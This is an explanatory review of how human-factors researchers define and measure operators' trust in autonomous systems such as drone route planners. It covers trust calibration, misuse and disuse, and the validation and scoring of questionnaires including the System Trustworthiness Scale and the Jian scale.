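# Measuring operators' trust in autonomous systems and its effect on their decisions

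## What trust in an autonomous system is and when it is appropriate

Operators are people who supervise systems that act or give advice on their own, such as drones, automated vehicles and decision aids. These systems make mistakes, so operators must judge when to let the system act and when to step in, and trust influences that judgment. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, measure trust to find out whether operators trust a system about as much as it deserves, and whether a different interface or more training would help.

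Suppose an operator supervises a drone carrying medical supplies across a mountain valley. The wind picks up, and the drone's planning software proposes a new route over a ridge. The operator has about twenty seconds to accept or reject the route, which is too little time to check it by hand. A bad choice could result in the loss of the aircraft and its cargo.

Four terms describe different parts of this situation. Trustworthiness is how far the planner deserves trust, given what it can do in that wind and over that terrain. Perceived trustworthiness is what the operator believes about this, for instance that the planner has a current map and copes well with gusts. Trust is the operator's attitude that the planner will help get the supplies delivered. Reliance is what the operator does, in this case accepting the route. Any of these can differ from the others. The operator may believe the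 planner is good in high wind when it is poor, and an operator who distrusts the planner may still accept its route because there is no time to find a better one.

### Trust as an attitude

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual has something to lose. This is the most widely adopted definition, according to *Trust in automated vehicles* (Walker, Forster and colleagues, 2023). Where there is no uncertainty or no risk, certainty and control take the place of trust (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021, *Measurement of Trust in Automation*). Experimenters therefore build stakes into their tasks, such as performance bonuses in a study of pasteurization controllers and a simulated attack in a study of aids for planning convoy routes.

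Lee and See call trust an attitude because they follow a framework by the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behavior as far as circumstances allow. Because the drone operator believes that the planner handles gusts, they feel some trust in it. That trust leads them to intend to accept the planner's route, and they then accept it.

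Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, placed trust one step later, at the intention. Writing about people at work, they defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. They distinguished this willingness from both the act of taking a risk and the other party's trustworthiness.

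The definition of trust affects what an experiment can show. Lee and See argue that defining trust as an intention or a behavior confuses its effects with those of workload, self-confidence and the operator's awareness of the situation. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022) notes, for example, that operators with a very high workload are likely to rely on an automated assistant even if they do not trust it. Operators also sometimes trust the automation and mean to use it but have no time to switch it on.

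Trust and reliance generally rise together, according to *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023), but the strength of the relationship varies widely. When 17 military aviators completed a simulated multitasking exercise, their trust questionnaire scores did not predict how much they used the automation (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025, *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*). A study this small could have missed a modest relationship, but its result still makes it risky to infer reliance from a trust score.

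### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See group people's reasons for trusting automation into performance, process and purpose, a division Lee and Moray proposed in 1992. They match these to ability, integrity and benevolence, the qualities that Mayer and colleagues had identified as the main reasons for trusting a person.

| Ground | What it concerns | Counterpart in a person | In the drone case |
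|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | What the system does and how well it has done it so far | Ability: skills that give the person influence in some domain | The planner's last forty routes all cleared the terrain |
| Process | How the system works and whether its methods suit the situation | Integrity: keeping to principles that the trusting party accepts | The planner keeps a fixed height above the ground and allows for gusts in its fuel estimate |
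| Purpose | Why designers built the system and whether the present use fits their intent | Benevolence: wanting to do good to the trusting party | The designers meant the planner for cargo flights in mountains |

The match is loose in places. Mayer and colleagues apply their definition only to parties that seem to act with volition, and their example of benevolence is a mentor who wants to help a protégé without any reward. A route planner has no such wishes, so Lee and See replace benevolence with the designers' intent. They add that this ground often depends on whether anyone has told the operator what the designers intended. Kohn and colleagues consider this the part of the older model that fits machines least well, because people may not see integrity or benevolence in some automated agents at all. Operators may therefore find questions about purpose harder to answer than questions about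 performance. The System Trustworthiness Scale (STS), a questionnaire by Alarcon and colleagues, has a subscale for each of the three grounds.

What operators can foresee depends on the grounds for their trust. An operator who has only watched the planner produce forty good routes cannot tell how it will deal with a crane that went up last week, but one who knows that the planner uses a map from last spring will expect it to miss the crane. People also infer one ground from another, for example sound methods from good performance. Lee and See report that trust tends to be stable when it has several grounds and fragile when it has only one, which may explain why trust in automation sometimes survives a fault and sometimes collapses after it.

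### Misuse and disuse

Operators can rely on an autonomous system too much or too little, and the usual terms for these errors, misuse and disuse, come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Misuse is overreliance, as when an operator accepts a route that leads into a ridge. Disuse is neglect or underuse, as when an operator rejects a sound route and flies a worse one by hand.

Lee and See give real cases of both misuse and disuse. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it crashed the aircraft. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In a case of disuse, some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit.

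False alarms are a common cause of disuse, according to Parasuraman and Riley, often because designers set the alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. Suppose an obstacle lies in the drone's path on 1 flight in 500, and a collision alarm sounds on every such flight and on 2 percent of the others. In 10,000 flights, the alarm sounds about 20 times for a real obstacle and about 200 times when there is none. Roughly ten alarms in eleven are false, so an operator who starts to ignore them is responding to real experience, even though the alarm has never missed an obstacle.

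Parasuraman and Riley also describe automation abuse, in which designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the people who will work with the automation. Abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, so an evaluator who finds either should examine the design of the job as well as the operator.

Treating each decision as either acceptance or rejection makes misuse and disuse easy to discuss, but Lee and See acknowledge that reliance is often a matter of degree. The drone operator could accept the route but watch the flight more closely than usual, or accept every leg except the one over the ridge.

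### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Misuse and disuse depend partly on how well trust matches what the system can do. Lee and See describe the match with three properties.

Calibration is how closely a person's trust matches the system's capabilities. If the planner's routes are sound 90 percent of the time and the operator expects about 90 percent, trust is well calibrated. An operator who expects 99 percent overtrusts the planner, and one who expects 60 percent distrusts it. Lee and See's diagram plots trust against capability, with good calibration as the diagonal line. This requires both quantities to share a scale, which most trust questionnaires do not provide. A score of 5 out of 7 has no obvious equivalent in the percentage of sound routes, so the score alone cannot show whether an operator overtrusts or distrusts the planner.

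Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose an operator supervises two drones with different planners. One planner is right 95 percent of the time and the other 60 percent, but the operator expects the better one to be right 80 percent of the time and the worse one 75 percent. Resolution is poor because the planners differ by 35 points in capability and only 5 points in the operator's trust. If the two planners propose equally many routes, the operator's average expectation and the average capability are both 77.5 percent. An evaluator who compared only the averages would conclude that the operator's trust is perfectly calibrated, even though the operator underrates the better planner by 15 points and overrates the worse one by 15.

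Specificity is whether an operator trusts the right components or trusts at the right times. Lee and See call the first kind functional specificity and the second temporal specificity. If a planner is very good at avoiding terrain but poor at estimating fuel, an operator with high functional specificity accepts its path but checks its fuel figure. If the drone loses its satellite signal for three minutes in a deep valley, trust in its position should drop during the outage and then recover. An operator with low temporal specificity trusts the position as much during the outage as before it.

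Trust that is specific to particular situations also lets an operator use a flawed system. Mayer and colleagues argue that predictability is not enough to justify trust, since a boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news is predictable. A route planner that always ignores power lines is predictable in the same way, but an operator who knows about this fault can reject its routes near power lines and accept them elsewhere.

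### Where trust comes from and when to measure it

In 2015 Hoff and Bashir reviewed the experiments that had followed Lee and See's paper and classified the sources of variation in trust as dispositional, situational or learned. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues observe that this classification also suggests different times to measure trust.

Dispositional trust is a person's tendency to trust automation in general. *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)* (2024) traces the idea to "propensity to trust" in Mayer and colleagues' model. Walker and colleagues list age, gender, culture and personality among the influences on it. Because dispositional trust is fairly stable, an evaluator needs to measure it only once, before the operator encounters the system. The evaluator can then check whether the group that received a new interface was already more trusting.

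People disposed to trust automation do not necessarily monitor it poorly. In an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, cited by Lee and See, people who scored high on a scale of complacency toward automation detected 53.4 percent of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, while low scorers detected 18.7 percent. One surprising result does not establish that trusting people monitor better, but it is a reason not to use disposition scores to identify careless operators.

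Learned trust comes from what a person knows about the particular system. *Trust Calibration in IDEs* (2024), a paper on AI assistants for programmers, explains that Hoff and Bashir divide it into initial and dynamic learned trust. Initial learned trust exists before first use and is based on reputation, brand and experience with similar systems. Dynamic learned trust changes as the person works with the system. An evaluator can measure initial learned trust between the briefing and the first flight, but has to measure dynamic learned trust repeatedly.

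A road study by Beggiato and colleagues, which Walker and colleagues describe, suggests how long to keep measuring trust. Fifteen drivers used adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, ten times on the same route over two months. Their trust rose steeply after the first session and reached a stable level after the fifth, so a single questionnaire after the first drive would have measured trust before it stabilised. Even the stable level should be interpreted with caution, because drivers tend to forget system limits that they have read about but never met on the road.

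Situational trust is an operator's trust at a particular moment. It depends on outside conditions such as task difficulty, workload and risk, and on the operator's passing states, such as mood and self-confidence. These can change within minutes, so the evaluator needs to measure trust close to the decision of interest and record the conditions at the time. For example, a questionnaire given at the end of an hour's flight cannot measure how much the operator trusted the planner when the wind picked up.

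Walker and colleagues find the boundary between situational and learned trust unclear, because operators learn from every situation they go through. They prefer to separate the expectations a person has before use from the calibration that happens during use. Either scheme requires at least one measurement before the operator first uses the system and several afterward. Walker and colleagues also argue that evaluators should measure experience by the range of situations a person has encountered, not by hours or distance. By that standard, an operator with a hundred flights in calm weather is still inexperienced in wind.

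### Why an increase in trust is not always an improvement

Walker and colleagues complain that some researchers still aim for the highest possible trust regardless of the technology. In the drone case, that aim could do harm. Suppose a new display gives the planner's reasons for each route, which increases its transparency (how much an interface shows of what the system is doing, why, and what it expects to happen). The operators' average trust score rises from 4.5 to 5.5 out of 7. The same increase may be good news if they had been rejecting sound routes, but if they had already been accepting too many bad ones, the display has probably made things worse.

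The evaluator learns more from the operators' decisions. In a hypothetical test with 100 routes, 70 of them sound, operators accepted 55 sound routes and 10 bad ones with the old display, and 65 sound routes and 22 bad ones with the new one. Trust and reliance both rose with the new display. Whether ten more good deliveries justify 12 more flights toward a hillside depends on how serious a crash would be.

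Operators can also make good decisions for the wrong reasons. If every bad route in the test crossed a ridge, operators could do well by rejecting all ridge crossings, without knowing why the planner fails. They would then accept a bad route along the valley floor when the map was out of date. To detect this, the evaluator has to ask operators what they think the planner is doing and what they expect it to do in conditions the test did not include. The evaluator needs evidence of operators' attitudes, decisions and understanding, as well as a separate measurement of how well the planner performs in the same wind and over the same terrain.

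## How the System Trustworthiness Scale works

"STS" stands for more than one questionnaire. Alarcon, Capiola and colleagues introduced the System Trustworthiness Scale, which measures perceived trustworthiness, in *Development and Validation of the System Trustworthiness Scale* (*Human Factors*, 2024; published online in 2023). The Situational Trust Scale for Automated Driving (STS-AD) has six items about trust in a particular driving situation. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) uses an eight-item version of the STS-AD for AI systems in general, and shortens its name to STS as well. Scores from these questionnaires are not comparable, so readers need to check which one a paper cites.

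### Writing items from theory

Each item in such a questionnaire is a statement that people rate, usually from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Researchers write several items for each belief because a single answer depends on the wording as well as the belief. Similar answers to differently worded items are more likely to come from the belief than from the wording.

Alarcon and colleagues wrote their items from theory, starting with the definitions of performance, process and purpose. *Development of a Chinese Human-Automation Trust Scale* (2024) describes this step in detail for a separate questionnaire with the same theoretical basis. For that questionnaire, the researchers wrote 21 items, seven for each of the three concepts. Of the performance items, two concerned how predictable the automation's actions were, three its ability, and two how reliably it acted. Of the purpose items,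 two restated the definition and five concerned faith and benevolence.

Such choices affect what a score means. The Chinese scale counts predictability as part of performance. *Feasibility of a multimodal AI-based clinical assessment platform in emergency care*, a pilot study of a medical AI system, uses a questionnaire that counts it as part of process. An operator who finds a planner unpredictable would therefore lower the performance score on the Chinese scale but the process score on the other questionnaire.

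Researchers usually write more items than they need and then remove the weak ones. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) started with 60 items about how predictable a system feels and kept six. They chose the six partly through cognitive interviews, in which people explain what they take each item to mean.

### Exploratory factor analysis

Alarcon and colleagues next used exploratory factor analysis, a statistical method for finding out which items people answer alike. It treats each answer as a mixture of something the item shares with other items, which statisticians call a factor, and something particular to that item. In standardized form, the answer to item *i* is

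x<sub>i</sub> = λ<sub>i</sub>F + e<sub>i</sub>

where F is the person's position on the factor, e<sub>i</sub> is the part particular to the item, and λ<sub>i</sub> is the loading, or how strongly the item reflects the factor. When two items share only this factor, the correlation between them is the product of their loadings.

If one performance item has a loading of 0.8 and another 0.7, answers to them should correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Suppose a process item has a loading of 0.8 on a separate factor, and the two factors correlate at 0.5 because people who think a system performs well tend to approve of its methods. The process item should then correlate with the first performance item at only 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.32. A questionnaire of 21 items produces 210 such correlations, and the software finds the factors and loadings that would best reproduce them.

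The analysis is exploratory because the researchers do not specify in advance which items belong together. They still have to decide how many factors to keep and which items to drop. They often consider dropping an item that loads on two factors. For example, the statement "the planner copes with wind because it updates its forecast" would probably load on both performance and process, so an evaluator who saw a low rating would not know which of the two the operator doubted. Alarcon and colleagues arrived at three factors, which match the three grounds for trust that Lee and See had described.

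### Confirmatory factor analysis

An exploratory analysis can pick up chance patterns in one sample. A few unusual respondents may make two items correlate strongly, and researchers who select items by their loadings will tend to choose items whose loadings are high by chance. Alarcon and colleagues therefore ran a confirmatory factor analysis on new data. In this kind of analysis, researchers typically state beforehand which items belong to which factor, set all other loadings to zero, and check how closely the model reproduces the correlations in the data.

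Several statistics summarize the fit. Chi-square (χ²) increases with the gap between model and data, but for a given gap it also increases with the number of respondents, N. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) corrects for this:

RMSEA = √[(χ² − df) / (df × (N − 1))]

Here df stands for degrees of freedom, roughly the number of ways the data could have contradicted the model. Lower values are better. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much better the model fits than one in which no items correlate, and a perfect fit has a CFI of 1.

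For example, Lee, Alarcon and Capiola (2022), in *I Think You Are Trustworthy, Need I Say More?*, asked 484 workers in the United States to rate their supervisors' ability, integrity and benevolence, the human counterparts of performance, process and purpose. For the 17-item questionnaire by Mayer and Davis, χ² was 358.80 with 116 degrees of freedom, so RMSEA was √[242.80 / (116 × 483)], or about 0.07. CFI was 0.93, and Lee and colleagues judged the fit adequate. They judged the fit of another questionnaire poor, with an RMSEA of 0.11 and a CFI of 0.89. The cutoffs are conventions, so narrowly missing one does not refute a model.

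Even an excellent fit would show only that the answers form the expected groups. People might still be rating something other than trustworthiness, such as how much they like the display.

### Internal consistency

Researchers also check how closely people's answers agree within each group of items. The usual measure of this internal consistency is Cronbach's alpha. For items with equal variances, it depends on the number of items, k, and the average correlation between them, r:

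α = kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

A long questionnaire can have a high alpha even though its items agree only moderately. When the average correlation between items is 0.5, four items have an alpha of 0.80 and twelve have an alpha of 0.92. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* used the 12-item Trust in Automation Scale without its first item, and the other eleven had an alpha of 0.92 to 0.94, with average correlations of 0.50 to 0.60. By contrast, a four-item measure of workers' willingness to be vulnerable to their supervisors had an alpha of only 0.46 in Lee and colleagues' sample, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.18.

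A high alpha does not show that the items all measure one belief. Suppose three performance items and three process items correlate at 0.7 within each group but only 0.3 between groups. Alpha for all six items is still about 0.84. Evaluators who use the STS should therefore calculate alpha separately for each subscale.

### Manipulating the factors and testing validity

Alarcon and colleagues also examined the effect of manipulating the factors. In this kind of experiment, researchers change one property of a system and see whether the matching subscale changes more than the others. For example, they could give two groups the same description of a route planner's methods, but show one group a planner whose routes are sound 95 percent of the time and the other a planner whose routes are sound 70 percent of the time. The second group should rate performance clearly lower. It may also rate process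 slightly lower, since people infer sound methods from good results, but if all three subscales fell equally, that would suggest they measure a single overall impression.

The remaining tests concerned divergent and predictive validity. A scale has divergent validity if its scores do not correlate too strongly with measures of something different. If STS scores correlated at 0.95 with people's general disposition to trust machines, they would carry almost no information about the particular system. A scale has predictive validity if its scores predict an outcome that the theory links to perceived trustworthiness, such as willingness to rely on the system. This evidence is weaker when the outcome is measured by another questionnaire in the same sitting, because someone who tends to give high ratings will give them on both.

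### Administering and scoring the scale

An evaluator who uses the STS names the system in the items, so that operators know what they are rating. Changing one word can be enough, as when *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* replaced "system" with "AI" in another questionnaire, giving items such as "I am confident in the AI". The name should match the component under study, because operators who rate "the drone" may have its motors and radio link in mind, while those who rate "the route planner" will probably think only of the planner. The evaluator should also keep the wording the same across the groups and sessions being compared.

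Operators need some experience with the system before they complete the STS. In *Explicating the trust process for effective human interaction with artificial intelligence*, Alarcon and Capiola (2025) propose that general beliefs about machines influence people's first impressions of a new system, and that this influence weakens as they learn more about it. STS scores collected just after a briefing may therefore reflect operators' opinions of automation in general, and are useful mainly as a baseline.

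Careless answers are another problem, especially online. Lee and colleagues excluded 85 of the 569 people who completed their survey. They checked for missing answers, failures to follow an instruction to choose a particular response, and pages finished in less than two seconds per item.

The evaluator scores the scale by averaging each operator's answers within each subscale. If a questionnaire contains negatively worded items, the evaluator first reverses the answers to those items, so that a 2 on a scale from 1 to 7 becomes a 6.

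Suppose, for illustration, that each subscale has four items, answered from 1 to 7. After an afternoon with the route planner, operator A answers 6, 7, 6 and 6 on performance; 2, 3, 2 and 2 on process; and 5, 5, 4 and 5 on purpose. Operator B answers near the midpoint on every item.

| | Performance | Process | Purpose | All twelve items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator A | 6.25 | 2.25 | 4.75 | 4.42 |
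| Operator B | 4.50 | 4.25 | 4.50 | 4.42 |

The two operators have the same total but need different things. Operator A believes that the planner produces good routes but thinks poorly of how it produces them, or cannot tell how it does so. The most likely fault in the interface is that it shows a route without reasons. It could show the wind estimate, the age of the map and the planned height above the ground alongside the route. A longer record of successful flights would do little for operator A, who already rates performance highly, but it might help operator B, who has no especially low score.

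Operator A may instead have given the low process score after seeing exactly how the planner works and concluding, perhaps rightly, that its method is unsuitable for mountains. In that case, more transparency would not raise the score, and the evaluator should pass the objection on to the engineers. The evaluator can use a short interview to find out which explanation applies.

Small differences between subscales matter less. If a subscale has an alpha of 0.85 and operators' scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, the standard error of one person's score is 1 × √(1 − 0.85), or about 0.39 points. The standard error of the difference between two such scores is about 0.55 points, so a gap of half a point could easily be noise, unlike operator A's gap of 4 points.

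Real ratings usually vary less across the three dimensions than in this example. In the emergency care study, which used a five-point scale, the average ratings were 3.62 for performance, 4.12 for process and 4.40 for purpose. Reporting only their mean, 4.05, would hide that respondents rated the developers' intentions higher than the system's competence.

### The case for a single total

Lee and colleagues' results with supervisors give some reason to doubt that people distinguish the three grounds. When they combined two questionnaires into 28 items, a model with three correlated factors fitted poorly, with a CFI of 0.85. The best model, with a CFI of 0.92, had one general factor behind every item and three smaller factors for ability, benevolence and integrity. The general factor accounted for 76 percent of the items' shared variance. Lee and colleagues concluded that in practice researchers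 could reasonably treat such ratings as measuring one thing.

They also found that adding the smaller factors raised the explained share of variation in workers' trust from 34 to 53 percent. For counterproductive behavior at work, such as covering up mistakes, the share rose from zero to 43 percent, almost entirely because of integrity. However, only two items loaded substantially on the integrity factor, and both were negatively worded, so some of that improvement may come from how people respond to negative statements rather than from their beliefs about integrity.

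People can often see a machine's results without knowing anything about its methods, so they may separate the two more easily than they separate a supervisor's ability from the supervisor's integrity. An evaluator can check this by correlating the three STS subscales. Profiles like operator A's are worth interpreting if the subscales correlate at 0.5, but at 0.9 most differences between subscale scores are noise and a single total loses little information.

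### Measurement equivalence

Suppose operators give a route planner an average process score of 5.0 and an image classifier 4.5. They may think less of the classifier's methods, or they may only have understood the items differently for the two systems. One of Schuff and colleagues' items is "I can tell the reasons for the system's decisions." People may think of wind and terrain when they rate a route planner, but of the underlying mathematics when they rate an image classifier. They may then rate the classifier 2 points lower on this item even if they find both systems equally clear. In a four-item subscale, that would lower the average by half a point, which is the whole difference between the two scores.

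Researchers test for this problem with a multigroup confirmatory factor analysis. They fit the same model to both sets of answers and then constrain more and more of its parts to be equal across the two sets. One of these parts is the intercept, the answer the model predicts for a person at the zero point of the factor. The 2-point drop in the example is a difference in intercepts.

| Level of equivalence | What is equal in both groups | What an evaluator can compare |
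|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which factor | The general structure of the answers, but no scores |
| Metric | The loadings as well | Relationships, such as how strongly process scores go with reliance |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Average scores |

The researchers accept each level if the model fits about as well after that step. Lee and colleagues cite a common guideline that CFI should change by less than 0.01, but add that there are no fixed rules.

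Harris, Alarcon and colleagues ran the first test of this kind on the STS in *Measurement Equivalence of the System Trustworthiness Scale Across Tasks* (2026). They used multigroup confirmatory factor analyses to compare answers from two tasks and found evidence of equivalence. This gives evaluators some justification for comparing STS averages across tasks, because a difference is less likely to come from how people understood the items. The justification is stronger for tasks that resemble the two in the study. Harris and Alarcon helped develop the scale, so a test by an unconnected team would be valuable. They and their coauthors call for further research on measurement differences.

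Even if the scale is equivalent across tasks, it may not be equivalent across groups of people. Experienced pilots and university students may mean different things when they rate how well a planner performs. Translation is another source of differences. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026) reports only partial equivalence across countries for a separate questionnaire, the Human-Computer Trust Scale, meaning that some of the loadings or intercepts differed.

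Using the scale repeatedly also requires its own evidence. An operator who has never seen the planner fail may rate its performance by how smooth its routes look. After a near miss, the same operator may rate it by how well it avoids terrain. The score could then fall because the operator's standard has changed, even if they had always thought the planner was mediocre at avoiding terrain.

Most evaluators have too few participants to run these tests themselves. Lee and colleagues aimed for about 500 respondents to fit their models, while a study of working operators may have fewer than 20. Evaluators with small samples therefore depend on published evidence from similar operators and tasks.

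### Limits of the scale

The STS measures an operator's beliefs about a system, but an operator with favorable beliefs may still be unwilling to rely on it when the risk is high. Alarcon and Capiola point out that people may tolerate a misclassification in a recycling plant but not in an autonomous vehicle. An operator could give a route planner identical STS ratings on two flights, yet accept its route when carrying blankets and not when carrying a valley's only antivenom. An evaluator interested in willingness has to ask about it separately.

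A high process score also does not show that the operator understands the system. Alarcon and Capiola use "understanding" to mean a person's picture of a system, which they accept can be wrong. In an experiment by Schuff and colleagues, 200 people rated the predictability of a program that classifies the sentiment of texts, and also tried to predict its output. Explanations changed how predictable people found the program, but not how often they predicted it correctly. When the researchers made the program more random, predictions got worse but people did not find it less predictable. People who trusted the program more also tended to predict it less accurately. A new display could therefore raise operator A's process score from 2.25 to 5 without improving operator A's predictions of what the planner will do.

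STS scores also don't show whether the operator's beliefs are correct. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI* (2025) addresses that separate question with a theoretical model. People can form favorable beliefs on poor evidence. Alarcon and Capiola cite a study by Ehsan and colleagues in which novices trusted an algorithm's output simply because it consisted of numbers. If a drone's display gave the planner's confidence to two decimal places, some operators might raise their ratings for the same reason, even if the figure was unrelated to how often the routes were sound.

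## Choosing a trust questionnaire

The STS is one of many questionnaires about trust in machines. Kohn and colleagues identified 30 in their review, but found that researchers most often wrote their own items, sometimes only one. An evaluator who writes their own items has no evidence of what the answers mean and cannot compare them with anyone else's.

Walker and colleagues argue that the main criterion for choosing a questionnaire is construct validity, which is how well it measures what it is meant to measure. They also list practical criteria, including economy and comparability with other studies. These criteria can conflict. For example, an evaluator who wants to question a drone operator every five minutes needs a short questionnaire, but a short one gives little detail about what the operator doubts.

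### The main alternatives to the STS

The most widely used questionnaire is a 12-item scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. It goes by several names (the Trust in Automation Scale, the Trust between People and Automation scale, the Trust in Automated Systems Survey and the Checklist for Trust), so studies that seem to use different questionnaires may have used the same 12 items. The Short Trust in Automation Scale (S-TIAS) consists of three of those items.

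Chancey and colleagues' scale (2017) has the same three subscales as the STS. They adapted it from a questionnaire by Madsen and Gregor to fit Lee and See's theory. TOAST, the Trust of Automated Systems Test, has one subscale for how well operators feel they understand a system and another for how well they think it performs. Kohn and colleagues call it one of the few measures that explicitly relate to an existing model of trust.

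| Questionnaire | What it measures | Items and subscales | Evidence of validity | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jian scale | Trust in a particular system, and distrust of it | 12 items: 7 on trust, 5 on distrust | Scores differ strongly between good and bad systems; the two groups of items recur in several samples | One-off comparisons, especially with earlier studies |
| S-TIAS | Overall trust in a particular system | 3 items, no subscales | Two online experiments with written scenarios | Repeated measurement |
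| Chancey scale | Beliefs about a particular system | Subscales for performance, process and purpose | Data from flight simulator experiments support the three subscales | Diagnosing an interface |
| TOAST | Felt understanding of a system and its perceived performance | 9 items in two subscales | Explicit basis in a model of trust | Finding out whether operators feel they know a system's limits |
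| STS-AD | Trust in an automated vehicle in one driving situation | 6 items, one score | Scores differ strongly between safe and unsafe driving | Particular driving situations |
| Human-Computer Trust Scale | Trust in a piece of technology | Items on risk, competence and benevolence | Only partial equivalence across countries | Comparisons within one country |
| PTT-A | A person's general propensity to trust automation | Statements about automation in general | Indirect, from a similar questionnaire | A baseline before first use |

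The PTT-A supplements the other scales by measuring dispositional trust, which operators have before they use a system. McGrath and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, used a similar six-item questionnaire with statements such as "My tendency to trust machines is high". In their first experiment, scores correlated at 0.41 to 0.67 with trust in systems that had performed well, but only at −0.09 to 0.15 with trust in systems that had performed badly. A visible failure may outweigh a person's general disposition, so a baseline score is likely to explain more of the variation in trust among operators whose system works well than among those who have just watched it fail.

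The questions should ask about trust in machines rather than trust in people. McGrath and colleagues also measured people's tendency to trust other people, and in most of their comparisons it had no significant correlation with trust in the system. However, *Psychometric properties of the Chinese version*, which tested a translation of the Jian scale on two samples totalling 818 adults, found a positive correlation between the scale and a measure of interpersonal trust.

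### How the Jian scale arose

Jian and colleagues asked people for words that describe trust and distrust, then had participants rate how closely each word was related to trust or distrust. Participants did this for trust in general, trust between people, and trust between people and machines. In a further study, participants compared words in pairs. The researchers then used cluster analysis to group the words by similarity, and based the 12 statements of their questionnaire on these groups.

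The first five statements express distrust, for example "I am wary of the system". The other seven mostly express trust, for example "The system is dependable". People rate each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). In the original scoring, the evaluator reverses the five distrust ratings and combines all 12 into one score.

Expert reviewers for the HRI Scale Database, an online catalogue of questionnaires for human-robot interaction research, found that Jian and colleagues met only 6 of the database's 13 guidelines when developing their scale. They did not define trust. They tested words but did not report how they turned them into statements, and it is unclear whether they ever tested the statements. They also reported no measure of internal consistency or test of validity. The reviewers add that the clusters behind the scale seem to match those for trust between people.

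That last fault may explain why some items suit machines poorly. "The system behaves in an underhanded manner" makes sense for a salesman but is a strange thing to ask about a route planner. An operator who thinks the planner is mediocre might answer 4 to all seven trust items, but 1 to all five distrust items because a planner cannot be deceptive or underhanded and has done no harm. After reversal, the five 1s become 7s, and the operator's mean score is (7 × 4 + 5 × 7) / 12 = 5.25, which makes a lukewarm operator look fairly trusting.

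This might contribute to the skew toward positive ratings that Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019) reported in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'*. They also found at least 100 reports that had used the scale unaltered, so the bias could affect many published results. However, the scores were not noticeably skewed in *Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)*, an experiment on decisions about hazardous weather in aviation. The average was 4.02 with the most basic version of the tool and 4.58 with the most accurate one, both fairly close to the midpoint of 4.

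A constant bias does little harm when an evaluator compares two displays with the same questionnaire, because it raises both averages by the same amount. It matters more when someone interprets a single average, for example by concluding that operators trust a planner because they scored it above 4.

### Evidence for the full scale and its short form

McGrath and colleagues ran many of the tests the scale had lacked. In each of their first two experiments, 270 people in the United States read a short description of an AI system and then rated it. One experiment varied how well the system had performed, and the other varied its integrity. In one scenario, a virtual assistant helps the reader choose a phone plan. The assistant had earlier recommended a plan with poor reception in the low-performance version, and had put sponsored plans at the top of the list without saying so in the low-integrity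 version.

The scale clearly detected these differences. In the performance experiment, trust in the self-driving car averaged 2.95 for the bad version and 4.55 for the good one, and trust in the medical app averaged 2.66 and 4.66. Across both experiments, trust in the good and bad versions differed by 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations, which is very large for psychology. The scale's alpha was 0.94 in both experiments.

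Trust scores also predicted whether people intended to use the system. In the performance experiment, participants' age, gender, education and general tendency to trust, together with the version of the scenario they read, explained 35 to 64 percent of the variation in intentions, depending on the system. Adding the trust score raised this to between 73 and 88 percent. These figures are high, but they probably overstate how well trust predicts intentions, because people answered both sets of questions in one sitting and "I can trust the system" is close in meaning to "I would follow the system's recommendation." Nobody in the experiments used a real system or had anything to lose.

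McGrath and colleagues built the S-TIAS by comparing how strongly each of the 12 items correlated with the other items and with people's intentions. On the best three, people rate how confident they are in the system, how reliable it is and how far they can trust it. The team then tested the short form in two more experiments, with 182 and 180 people. Everyone read about the phone-plan assistant, and about half rated it with the full scale and the rest with the short one.

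| Average score | Low performance | High performance | Low integrity | High integrity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Jian scale | 3.45 | 5.05 | 3.19 | 4.79 |
| S-TIAS | 2.66 | 5.22 | 2.92 | 5.30 |

The S-TIAS distinguished good assistants from bad ones at least as well as the full scale did, and it predicted intentions slightly better. Its alpha was 0.97, which for three items implies an average correlation between items of about 0.92, so the items are nearly redundant.

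The S-TIAS is quick to complete but doesn't show why trust changed. None of its items mentions integrity, yet scores fell almost as far for an assistant that favored sponsors as for one that gave bad advice. If an operator's score drops from 5 to 3, the evaluator needs another source to find out what went wrong. The evidence for the scale's main use, tracking trust over time, is also incomplete. McGrath and colleagues recommend it for this purpose, but each person in their experiments completed it only once.

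### Are trust and distrust one dimension or two?

One score is enough if distrust is simply a lack of trust, but it may hide important differences if people can trust and distrust a system at once. Suppose one operator has never used the planner and answers 2 to every item, because they have no grounds for either trust or distrust. Another has seen it avoid terrain well but estimate fuel badly, and averages 4 on the trust items and 4.8 on the distrust items. Once the distrust items are reverse-scored, both operators have an overall score of 3.67, even though the first needs experience with the planner and the second needs a better fuel estimate.

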